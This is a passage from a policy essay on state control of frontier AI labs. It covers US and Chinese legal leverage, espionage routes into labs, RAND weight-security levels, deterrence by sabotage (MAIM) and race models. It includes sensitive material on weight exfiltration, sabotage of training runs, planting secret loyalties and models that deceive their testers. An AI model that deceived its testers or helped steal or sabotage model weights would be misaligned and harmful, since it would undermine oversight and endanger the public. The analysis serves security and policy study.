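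As of 6 December, the task force has set up working groups, commissioned a report and helped to set these dates, but it has announced no new rules. It has not said publicly whether labs must use Michael's reporting system, what would count as a reportable incident, or who could stop a training run. Kupor said in October that different federal agencies might regulate different parts of AI, but that it was too early to know what the task force would recommend.

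### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

Labs have been hiring people from the agencies that watch them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation which found that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and Anthropic from the wider intelligence community. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

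The labs say they hire former intelligence officers to guard against foreign spying. Anthropic told investors that people with false identities keep applying for its jobs. Former intelligence officers know how such operations work, so a lab that wants to keep its weights from a foreign state would be foolish not to hire some.

The recruits also make it easier for a government to stay informed, because an official who wants a quiet conversation with a lab will find a former colleague there. No public evidence shows former officers secretly reporting on their employers, and they could equally help a lab notice American surveillance. Staff also move in the other direction. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

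Some of Anthropic's recruits work in "internal risk" roles, monitoring the company's own staff. Methods for finding spies can also find employees who talk to journalists or outside safety researchers. After a seizure, the new managers would inherit those methods and a list of who has access to what.

### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

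The law doesn't mention AI or specify what help an agency can demand. Another article requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, and Chinese officials cite it when foreigners object. But a company has no clear way to have an independent judge review a demand before it complies. A lab ordered to hand over its weights could complain to a higher authority, but would probably have to obey in the meantime.

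Party organisations give the state a presence inside companies. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with three or more Party members, and company law requires firms to provide what the organisation needs to operate. In a private company, the party organisation has no general legal power to overrule managers. Its influence depends on who belongs to it and on how much managers fear the officials above it.

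China also makes some testing compulsory. Since August 2023, companies that offer AI services to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if those services could influence public opinion. The rules require output to uphold "core socialist values", so much of the testing concerns politics. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests could pass even if it is dangerously good at hacking.

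### How China steers its companies in practice

Chinese officials have steered technology companies without confiscating them. In April 2018 regulators shut down a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, which later became one of China's main AI developers. The next day its founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology, promising to strengthen Communist Party work in the company and hire thousands more content reviewers. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

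The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Chinese officials can influence AI companies without buying them, through government purchases, technical standards and access to computers that state-owned firms are building. They have a reason not to take ownership, because good researchers and fast experiments are hard to produce by command. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in China's economy. According to the article, China could push too hard and gradually burden its labs until they fall behind.

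Military–civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, is a policy of moving technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. It encourages military use of civilian AI but does not make every AI lab a weapons lab. Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from 2025 that mentioned the lab DeepSeek. The tenders show that the armed forces want to use DeepSeek's models, but they are weak evidence that the lab is helping, because anyone can download the models. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence work, but published no evidence. *The Cairo Review* found no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the military, and contrasted them with the American labs whose models the Pentagon already uses.

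The evidence for travel limits on Chinese AI staff comes from press reports. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The next month, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows that a rule covers the whole industry.

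If the reports are accurate, the limits protect secrets, but they also make it harder for Chinese researchers to leave a project they think is unsafe and keep some of them away from foreign colleagues who work on alignment. The American export order in June did something similar by barring foreign employees from Anthropic's models.

### Limits, courts and publicity

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
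| Help for intelligence agencies | Particular orders under particular laws | A general duty on every organisation and citizen |
| Tests before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Compulsory for many public services |
| State or party presence in a private lab | By agreement | Party organisation where there are enough members |
| Main way to resist | Sue, or speak publicly | Negotiate privately, or delay |
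| What the public learns | Court filings and leaks, but not the testing framework | Names of registered models, but few disputes |

The courts make the largest practical difference. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks, they stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Ant reorganised its business as the regulators wanted, and Ma later gave up control. Anthropic also angered its government by arguing in public, but it could sue, and it kept its two restrictions while the judges decided.

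American courts protect companies less when proceedings are secret. In 2007 Yahoo refused a government demand for users' communications and challenged it in the foreign intelligence court, whose hearings are closed. It lost in 2008, after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and the public didn't learn the details until 2014. A lab could be fighting a similar order now without its customers or most of its staff knowing.

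China is more open than the United States in some respects. Its internet regulator publishes lists of the AI services that have registered, though not the results of its tests. The US Commerce Department announced on a web page that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary testing, but took the page down soon afterwards.

Secrecy also affects how the United States and China judge each other. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will put national security above any lab's values or safety promises. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. These views give each government a reason to tie its own labs more closely to the state. If Washington published what it tests for and kept incident reports away from the agencies that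 plan attacks, Beijing would have somewhat less reason to assume the worst. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe Washington, and they might spy on it to check.

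## How spies and saboteurs reach AI projects

A foreign government has no legal power over an American lab, so it has to rely on infiltration. It can look for a willing employee, a careless supplier, a security flaw in the network or an unlocked room.

### Ways in

Employees already have badges, passwords and a reason to ask questions. An intelligence service can recruit someone on the staff, send its own officer to apply for a job, or threaten an employee's relatives at home. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, points out that many researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing uses family and financial ties to get information from people, including US citizens. But treating everyone with relatives in China as a suspect would put a large part of a lab's research staff under suspicion, presumably almost all of them innocent,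 and would still miss a spy with no such ties.

Spies or saboteurs could also tamper with equipment before it reaches a lab, since key parts of American data centres come from Chinese manufacturers and most of the chips come from Taiwan. Contractors are another risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company released it to selected partners. This kind of access lets people use a model but does not give them its weights.

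Hackers can break into AI projects over the network. In 2023 one reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. Such attacks are getting easier. *The AI Security Landscape*, June 2026 testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes AI agents that carry out complex hacking tasks by themselves.

Someone who gets into an office can plant a microphone or photograph a whiteboard, and someone who gets into a data centre can remove a disk or damage the cooling system. Computers also give off faint electrical and radio signals, which a nearby spy can sometimes use to work out what a machine is processing.

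| What the spy obtains | What the spy's government still needs | When it loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips to run the model | When the lab has a much better model |
| Research methods | Skilled researchers, chips and time | When others discover the same methods |
| Plans, such as the date of the next training run | Someone who can tell which plans matter | Often within months |
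| Hidden access to power, cooling or training software | A decision to use it | When the lab finds it or replaces the equipment |

### A copy or a recipe

A thief who has a model's weights and enough chips can run the model within days. The size of the files gives the lab some protection if it limits how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over two hours. If the lab let only 100 kilobytes a second leave the machines that hold the weights, the theft would take almost four months. A limit this strict is practical only for a model the lab has not released, because serving millions of customers generates far more traffic.

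AI development methods are compact and hard to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, describes them as spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. A spy can pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

Stolen research ideas still have to be made to work. Suppose a spy learns that a lab gets better results by having its models practise on a new kind of programming problem. Researchers at home still have to write the problems, build the software that marks the answers, choose dozens of settings and work out why early attempts failed. This may take a few weeks for people who have done similar work, and others may never manage it. They also need chips for their own training run.

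Stealing a model's weights doesn't give a thief the knowledge to build the next model, but this matters less as AI takes over AI research. If the stolen model can do a researcher's job, the thief can run as many copies of it as their chips allow. Near the critical moment, stealing weights could therefore give a thief most of the research skill they lack.

### What it takes to keep a state out

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, defines five security levels for model weights. Each level should stop a particular kind of attacker, and the report gives rough figures for that attacker's people, time and money.

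| Level | Should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same powers' highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

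*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier labs in general at roughly SL3 in 2026. Some are probably more secure than others, but at that level a determined state should be able to get in. A government that thought a model might determine who holds power would be unlikely to limit itself to ten hackers and a million dollars.

SL5 would require changes to nearly everything a lab does. The lab would have to keep the weights on isolated machines, let very few people near them, check its hardware for tampering and guard its buildings against intruders. Some of these measures take years because they are hard to add to a finished data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that has brought together more than 50 participants, including lab managers and national security officials, to write a standard. The project aims to protect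 labs against state attacks by 2028, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the project's director. That would be too late if the critical moment came in 2027, as some forecasters expected.

Research methods need protection separate from that given to model weights. RAND thinks methods are harder to secure than weights, but that securing them is still possible. It also thinks most frontier developers may already take the measures required at the lower of its security levels for research methods.

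The RAND figures also describe human attackers. If AI agents can replace most of the hundred experts in an SL4 attack, a criminal group may be able to afford such an attack. Labs can use the same agents to find and repair flaws in their own systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos, but they have to do so before an attacker finds them.

High security also makes a lab more dependent on its government. Only intelligence agencies know in detail how other intelligence agencies work, and only a government can vet staff against secret files. Nevo and colleagues expected labs to need such help to reach SL5, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. A lab may therefore have to give American intelligence agencies access in order to keep Chinese intelligence out, and officials who run its security would be well placed to take over the rest of the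 lab. Tight access rules could also exclude outside safety testers, unless the lab plans for their access from the start.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI security team sweeping a conference room in San Francisco found a recording device plugged into the back of a television, behind a small piece of toilet paper. Executives used the room for confidential discussions of research, strategy and dealings with the government. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the device had advanced encryption and a way of sending out data meant to escape monitoring. OpenAI called the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October.

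The FBI alleges that in the week before, Alfozan used his spouse's chatbot account to ask about building and encrypting a recorder. It also alleges that he looked up where OpenAI's leaders met, and that security cameras filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October, when the device was already gone. OpenAI found no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and their complaint does not allege spying. But in a later court filing, they wrote that he had often been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held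 in OpenAI case* (2026), they suggested that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both.

Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Tse saw "no spy story" in the case at that point. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), quotes a defence motion saying prosecutors had conceded that they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, then asked for his return to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to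 start in January 2027.

American prosecutors allege Saudi involvement when they think they can prove it. The Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* records that in 2019 the same federal prosecutors' office charged two former Twitter employees with acting as illegal Saudi agents. Unless the charges against Alfozan change, his case is evidence that one insider could bug an executive meeting room, but not that a government asked for it.

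### Two thousand pages from Google

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the networks that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

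In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and hoped to do business with state-controlled organisations, but prosecutors had not shown that any of his Chinese colleagues worked for the state or that he meant to give it the secrets. Chhabria thought the evidence only suggested an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison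 for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

The Chinese state could still have benefited despite the ruling. Under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, Chinese intelligence could have asked Ding's company for the files regardless of his intentions. But the company could not have run a Google model from the files. To use the designs in them, it would have needed engineers who understood them and a factory able to make the chips.

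### Are all the labs penetrated?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They based this on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former military hackers. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

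Much of this is impossible to check because the sources are anonymous and parts of the text are redacted. People who are unhappy with a lab's security are also more likely to talk about it. Supporting public examples include fake emails sent to OpenAI staff, a Chinese theft of a Microsoft encryption key, and the Ding case, which has since become weaker evidence of state spying. A former OpenAI researcher disagreed that managers underestimate the threat. The researcher, who admitted to guessing, thought they probably knew that China had got in and did not care, because the US government would punish them only lightly.

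The claim is probably right if penetration means only that Chinese intelligence has some source inside each lab. If a hypothetical lab has 3,000 employees, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing information to China, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, without counting contractors or hackers. The result depends on the one-in-a-thousand guess, but a lab would need extraordinarily loyal staff to be confident that it had no leak.

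It is much less certain that China can take the weights whenever it likes. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs distil Claude, but they would have little reason to spend money on that if they already had its weights. The best open Chinese models were also still months behind in mid-2026. However, an intelligence service might be keeping stolen weights secret from its own country's companies, because a public release could reveal the theft. The available evidence supports assuming that China knows a good deal about what the labs are doing, but it does not show that China has copies of their best models.

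In the Harris brothers' worst case, an American lab gets close to superintelligence, and Chinese spies steal what they need to reproduce its work. They then sabotage the lab's later training runs in ways that look like ordinary faults, while Chinese companies finish building superintelligence. The lab's research would then have helped China, even if the lab was racing to stay ahead of it.

### How much time spying saved the Soviet Union

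Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a near-copy in August 1949. Historians mostly estimate that spying saved it one or two years. In September 1951 it tested a lighter, more powerful bomb of its own design, which is consistent with that estimate, though the builders had learned from making the first one.

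Spying didn't save more time because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build reactors and plants to turn it into plutonium. Its first production reactor started up in June 1948, three years after Fuchs handed over the bomb's design. Soviet scientists also repeated much of the American work to make sure the intelligence was not a trick. And the most useful fact, that an atomic bomb works, became public at Hiroshima.

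The Soviet Union took four years from the end of the war to test an atomic bomb and would have needed five or six without its spies, so they saved it between a fifth and a third of the time. If stolen methods helped an AI lab in the same proportion, a lab six months behind would catch up five to nine weeks sooner. This is only a rough guide. Chips take the place of uranium in the comparison, and a Chinese lab that already had enough chips would gain more from stolen methods than the Soviet Union, which was short of uranium, gained from Fuchs's drawings.

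Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas Fuchs could hand over a description of the bomb but no plutonium. During an intelligence explosion, the thief would still have to keep stealing to keep up. If the leading lab were progressing at ten times the normal speed, a thief who needed one month to get a stolen model running would be ten months of normal progress behind by the time it ran. With fewer chips than the leader, the thief would then fall further behind. A single theft would matter most just before the explosion started, because both sides could then begin it with the same model.

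### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that is losing the race can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat could deter anyone from bidding for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

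*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its argument on an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research with no humans involved. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If the leading state lost control of its AI, everyone might die, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Since either outcome would endanger a rival state, a rational rival would act rather than wait.

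Hendrycks and colleagues think the rival could find out in time. To spy on most AI companies, it would need only one undiscovered flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone. It could then choose from a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on a lab's staff, devices and buildings
- stealing weights, quietly spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often
- openly hacking data centres and power plants, or deleting code
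- bombing them
- attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They also doubt that the leader could protect itself. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that expects its project to fail in this way has little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed, and that the likely result is a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

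This would be good for safety if it worked. Nobody would have to trust a rival's promises, and the delay would give alignment researchers more time.

### Would a rival recognise the moment?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country knowing for certain when missiles have hit it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act beforehand, based on an estimate of what a rival's AI is about to do.

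In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. Satellites can find large data centres and roughly indicate their power use, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. A discovery that let developers train models with far fewer chips would also make the number of chips a poor guide to progress.

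Defining a recursion is also difficult, because labs are automating their research gradually. If rivals agreed to act only against research with no humans involved, a lab like OpenBrain in *AI 2027* could avoid action by keeping a few dozen staff involved. A broader rule, such as acting once AI does most of the research, might soon cover every frontier lab.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree to inspections so that they needn't rely on spies. They suggest that AI systems could examine a lab's code on site and report whether the lab was keeping to agreed limits, without revealing anything else. That would help a great deal, but nobody has shown that it works on a frontier lab, and whoever is ahead could refuse. Hendrycks answered critics again, with Adam Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which compares the proposal with the alternatives. It is fair to ask critics to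 make the same comparison. The original paper argues that a voluntary pause would collapse without a way to check compliance, and that a single national project would provoke an attack.

Spies may not need to identify the exact moment either. If Gladstone is even roughly right, China can read enough internal messages to notice when researchers become frightened or excited. Those signs would probably justify more spying, but they are a poor basis for bombing a data centre, and China would have to trust its reading of the messages. The United States may have no equally good source in Chinese labs, in which case deterrence would restrain the Americans more than the Chinese.

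### Would sabotage stop a project or start a war?

The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, apparently about 1,000 of some 9,000, around the end of 2009. The worm showed that covert sabotage is possible, but it only delayed the programme, because Iran replaced the centrifuges and carried on enriching. Peter Wildeford (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubts that attacks on AI projects would be reliable enough for deterrence. Labs keep backups, so a spoiled training run may delay a project by weeks or months without ending it.

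Secrecy also weakens the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks because training runs are unpredictable, so a lab may mistake sabotage for bad luck. But a lab that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to change its plans. The reverse mistake could be worse. If a lab blamed China for a training run that failed by accident, the US government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

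The danger of war depends on what the rival does and when. Suppose the rival estimates a chance *p* that the project will end in domination or disaster if nobody interferes. Sabotage would remove a share *s* of that risk, but would lead to war with probability *w*. A rival that thinks war would be as bad as the outcome it fears will sabotage the project if *p* × *s* is greater than *w*.

Suppose sabotage would remove half the danger. A rival that puts *p* at 10 per cent should accept no more than a 5 per cent risk of war, so it might corrupt some training data but would be unlikely to bomb anything. At a *p* of 60 per cent, it should accept a risk of up to 30 per cent and might consider a missile strike. Threats of serious force are therefore least believable several years before the critical moment, when stopping a project would be easiest, and become believable when officials have little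 time to check what they are seeing.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to lower *w*. States could build data centres far from cities, tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. These measures would help, but a data centre usually belongs to a company with millions of customers, and attacking its power plant could cut off electricity to homes and hospitals. Chinese leaders might intend such an attack as a limited warning, but an American president might see it as an act of war.

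Sabotage could also make the leading AI less safe. A spy who corrupts training data to make a model less capable may accidentally damage its safeguards, or could deliberately give it a secret loyalty. Once a lab suspects tampering, its researchers can't be sure whether odd test results come from the model or from the attack. They might stop to investigate, or they might decide they don't have time if they believe a rival is catching up.

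### Why better security could alarm a rival

MAIM works only if labs stay vulnerable to foreign states. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect weights from terrorists, but they also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. SL5 is meant to stop the governments whose sabotage MAIM relies on. Security nearer SL4 might keep criminals out but still let a great power attack if it made the project a priority, though no lab could set its security that precisely.

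Each proposal has a good reason behind it. Weak security lets another state copy the model and run it with less care. But if security is very strong, the other state can't see what is happening or stop it quietly, so it may have to choose between doing nothing and using missiles. Inspections could reduce this second danger, but the lab would have to let foreign inspectors into a site it had secured against foreign spies.

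A government takeover would make this problem worse. Officials would probably move the work to guarded sites, require clearances and stop publication, all of which a rival could notice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a state project in the American desert that satellites could easily see and missiles could reach. If its underground data centres took several years to build, China would have that long to decide whether to attack.

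## What a takeover would do to the safety of AI

A takeover might provoke China, but it would let a government take some safety measures that competing companies find hard. Much would depend on whether officials used their new power to be careful or to develop AI faster.

### What a single project could do better

A takeover would make it easier to stop work on a dangerous model. Suppose three American labs each find that their newest model deceives its testers. A lab that stops to investigate may lose customers and researchers to the other two, so each has a reason to carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead. A government in charge of all three labs could set the same danger thresholds for each and halt work when a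 model crossed one, without handing the lead to a domestic competitor.

Pooling chips and researchers could also lengthen the lead over China. Aschenbrenner wanted a "healthy lead" so that the United States could use part of it to work on alignment during the intelligence explosion, and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find this plan incomplete because it assumes that China would not attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm, and that American leaders would want a safety regime. They see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. That judgement may be slightly harsh, since the president's task force has at least commissioned a report on model control.

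Security is a weaker argument for a takeover than it looks. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, an essay from the Oxford research institute Forethought, argues that a single project would probably make it harder for China to steal model weights than several would, but that China might also try harder and sooner. The essay adds that the government could help several companies with their security, so it may not need to merge them.

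*Should there be just one western AGI project?* also questions whether a government would use its power to pause. It suggests that slowing down could become politically harder even if the project's lead had grown. For example, officials might persuade Congress to spend $500 billion on beating China, telling everyone that there is no time to lose. If their researchers then asked for six months to study a strange test result, the larger lead would leave time for the delay, but the officials could struggle to justify it.

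### How a lead and hostility affect safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out well. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the leader's capability is 0.1 higher than the runner-up's, the runner-up can tie by accepting a chance of disaster ten percentage points higher than the leader's.

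A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to consider what the runner-up will do. Let *D* be the leader's capability advantage and *s* the leader's safety level.

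1. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
2. To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its chance of success is then about *s* − *D*, and success is worth 1.
3. It will therefore try to overtake if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *D*/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety to *D*/*e* before the runner-up has a reason to overtake. If *D*/*e* is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution. So its safety level is the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

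Suppose a government merges the American labs. Before the merger, the leading lab is 0.1 ahead of another American company, and *e* is 0.3. Afterwards, the nearest rival is a Chinese project 0.3 behind, but the armed forces are involved and each side may see the other's success as a catastrophe.

| | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 67% |
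| Merged, no extra hostility | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| Merged, hostility doubles | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Merged, complete hostility | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |

In the last row, the project becomes slightly less safe even though its lead triples, because enmity more than triples. The takeover improves safety only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity does.

This result depends on the takeover causing the hostility. If China already thought an American success would be as bad as a disaster, the leading lab had to worry about China even before the merger. With a lead of 0.3 over China and complete hostility, its safety could not have exceeded 0.30, so merging the labs would have made no difference. The model uses a single level of enmity for all teams, so it can't represent this case directly.

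In the model, merging labs does reduce the risk of disaster if nothing else changes. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity between teams is complete and all teams know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster falls from 83 per cent with five teams to 67 per cent with two. These figures are useful only for comparing situations within the model, not as forecasts.

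Its most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two completely hostile teams, the average chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if both know everyone's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take more risk, so spying on a rival lab could make both sides less careful, even if nobody steals anything.

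### What the formula leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the teams in their model, real teams have only rough estimates of each other's capability, may dislike some rivals more than others, and change their plans as the race goes on. In the model, the runner-up also cannot steal the leader's work, sabotage it or start a war. Any AI that serves its owner counts as a success, even if the owner uses it to become a dictator.

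Making AI safe takes knowledge as well as time, so a takeover that gives a lab more time could still reduce the testing it does. Suppose a lab has 20 people to test a new model for one month, or 20 person-months of testing. A takeover extends the time to three months, but 14 of the testers resign or fail to get clearances. The remaining six can do only 18 person-months of work, and the one person who understood a particular kind of deception by models may be among those who left.

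Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to help. An academic can publish a finding that a common test misses some kinds of deception, and companies can respond. If a classified project used that test, the academic wouldn't know to warn its staff, and they might not be free to say how their own model had done. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to hinder public debate about the risks and cooperation between American and Chinese safety researchers. They think this cooperation could succeed even if treaties fail, because whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

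### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for a national race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. Supporters of a race assume that the winner could overpower every other state, but that prospect also gives rivals a motive to attack, and MAIM relies on that motive.

Rivals that did not understand what superintelligence meant might not attack the United States, but they would not be racing either, so the United States would have no need to hurry. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be too large to conceal easily. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Good security would not remove the danger, since a rival that can't steal the research may turn to force.

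Katzke and Futerman also argue that the larger the advantage a state could gain from AI, the greater the danger of losing control of it. If AI improved gradually, other states would copy it or interfere before anyone got far ahead. An overwhelming advantage therefore requires very rapid improvement, which is when researchers would have the least time to find out whether their methods still worked on the new system.

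They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a state should hold back if *q* is above one in nine. Inspections could provide that much confidence even if they missed a good deal.

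The conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If the lone winner got 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other. If the value were above 10, a state would race whatever it believed about the other. Officials who were sure they could control superintelligence and avoid a war might well put the value that high, so the disagreement is largely about how likely disaster is.

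A state may also race despite thinking the danger is serious. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. Because it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it chooses the smaller risk and goes ahead.

The trap applies to a government that takes over a lab to win a race. A government could instead take over labs to make an agreement possible, since an official in charge of every American frontier project could promise Beijing that all of them would stop, which no single company can do. Inspectors would still have to check that the promise covered secret projects.

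It also matters whether China is racing at all, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that would benefit from it. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American military project intended to win a race could start one, which would mean a large rise in *e* in the race model.

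### What military goals would do to an AI

If the armed forces become an AI's developer, even a perfectly aligned system will pursue military goals.

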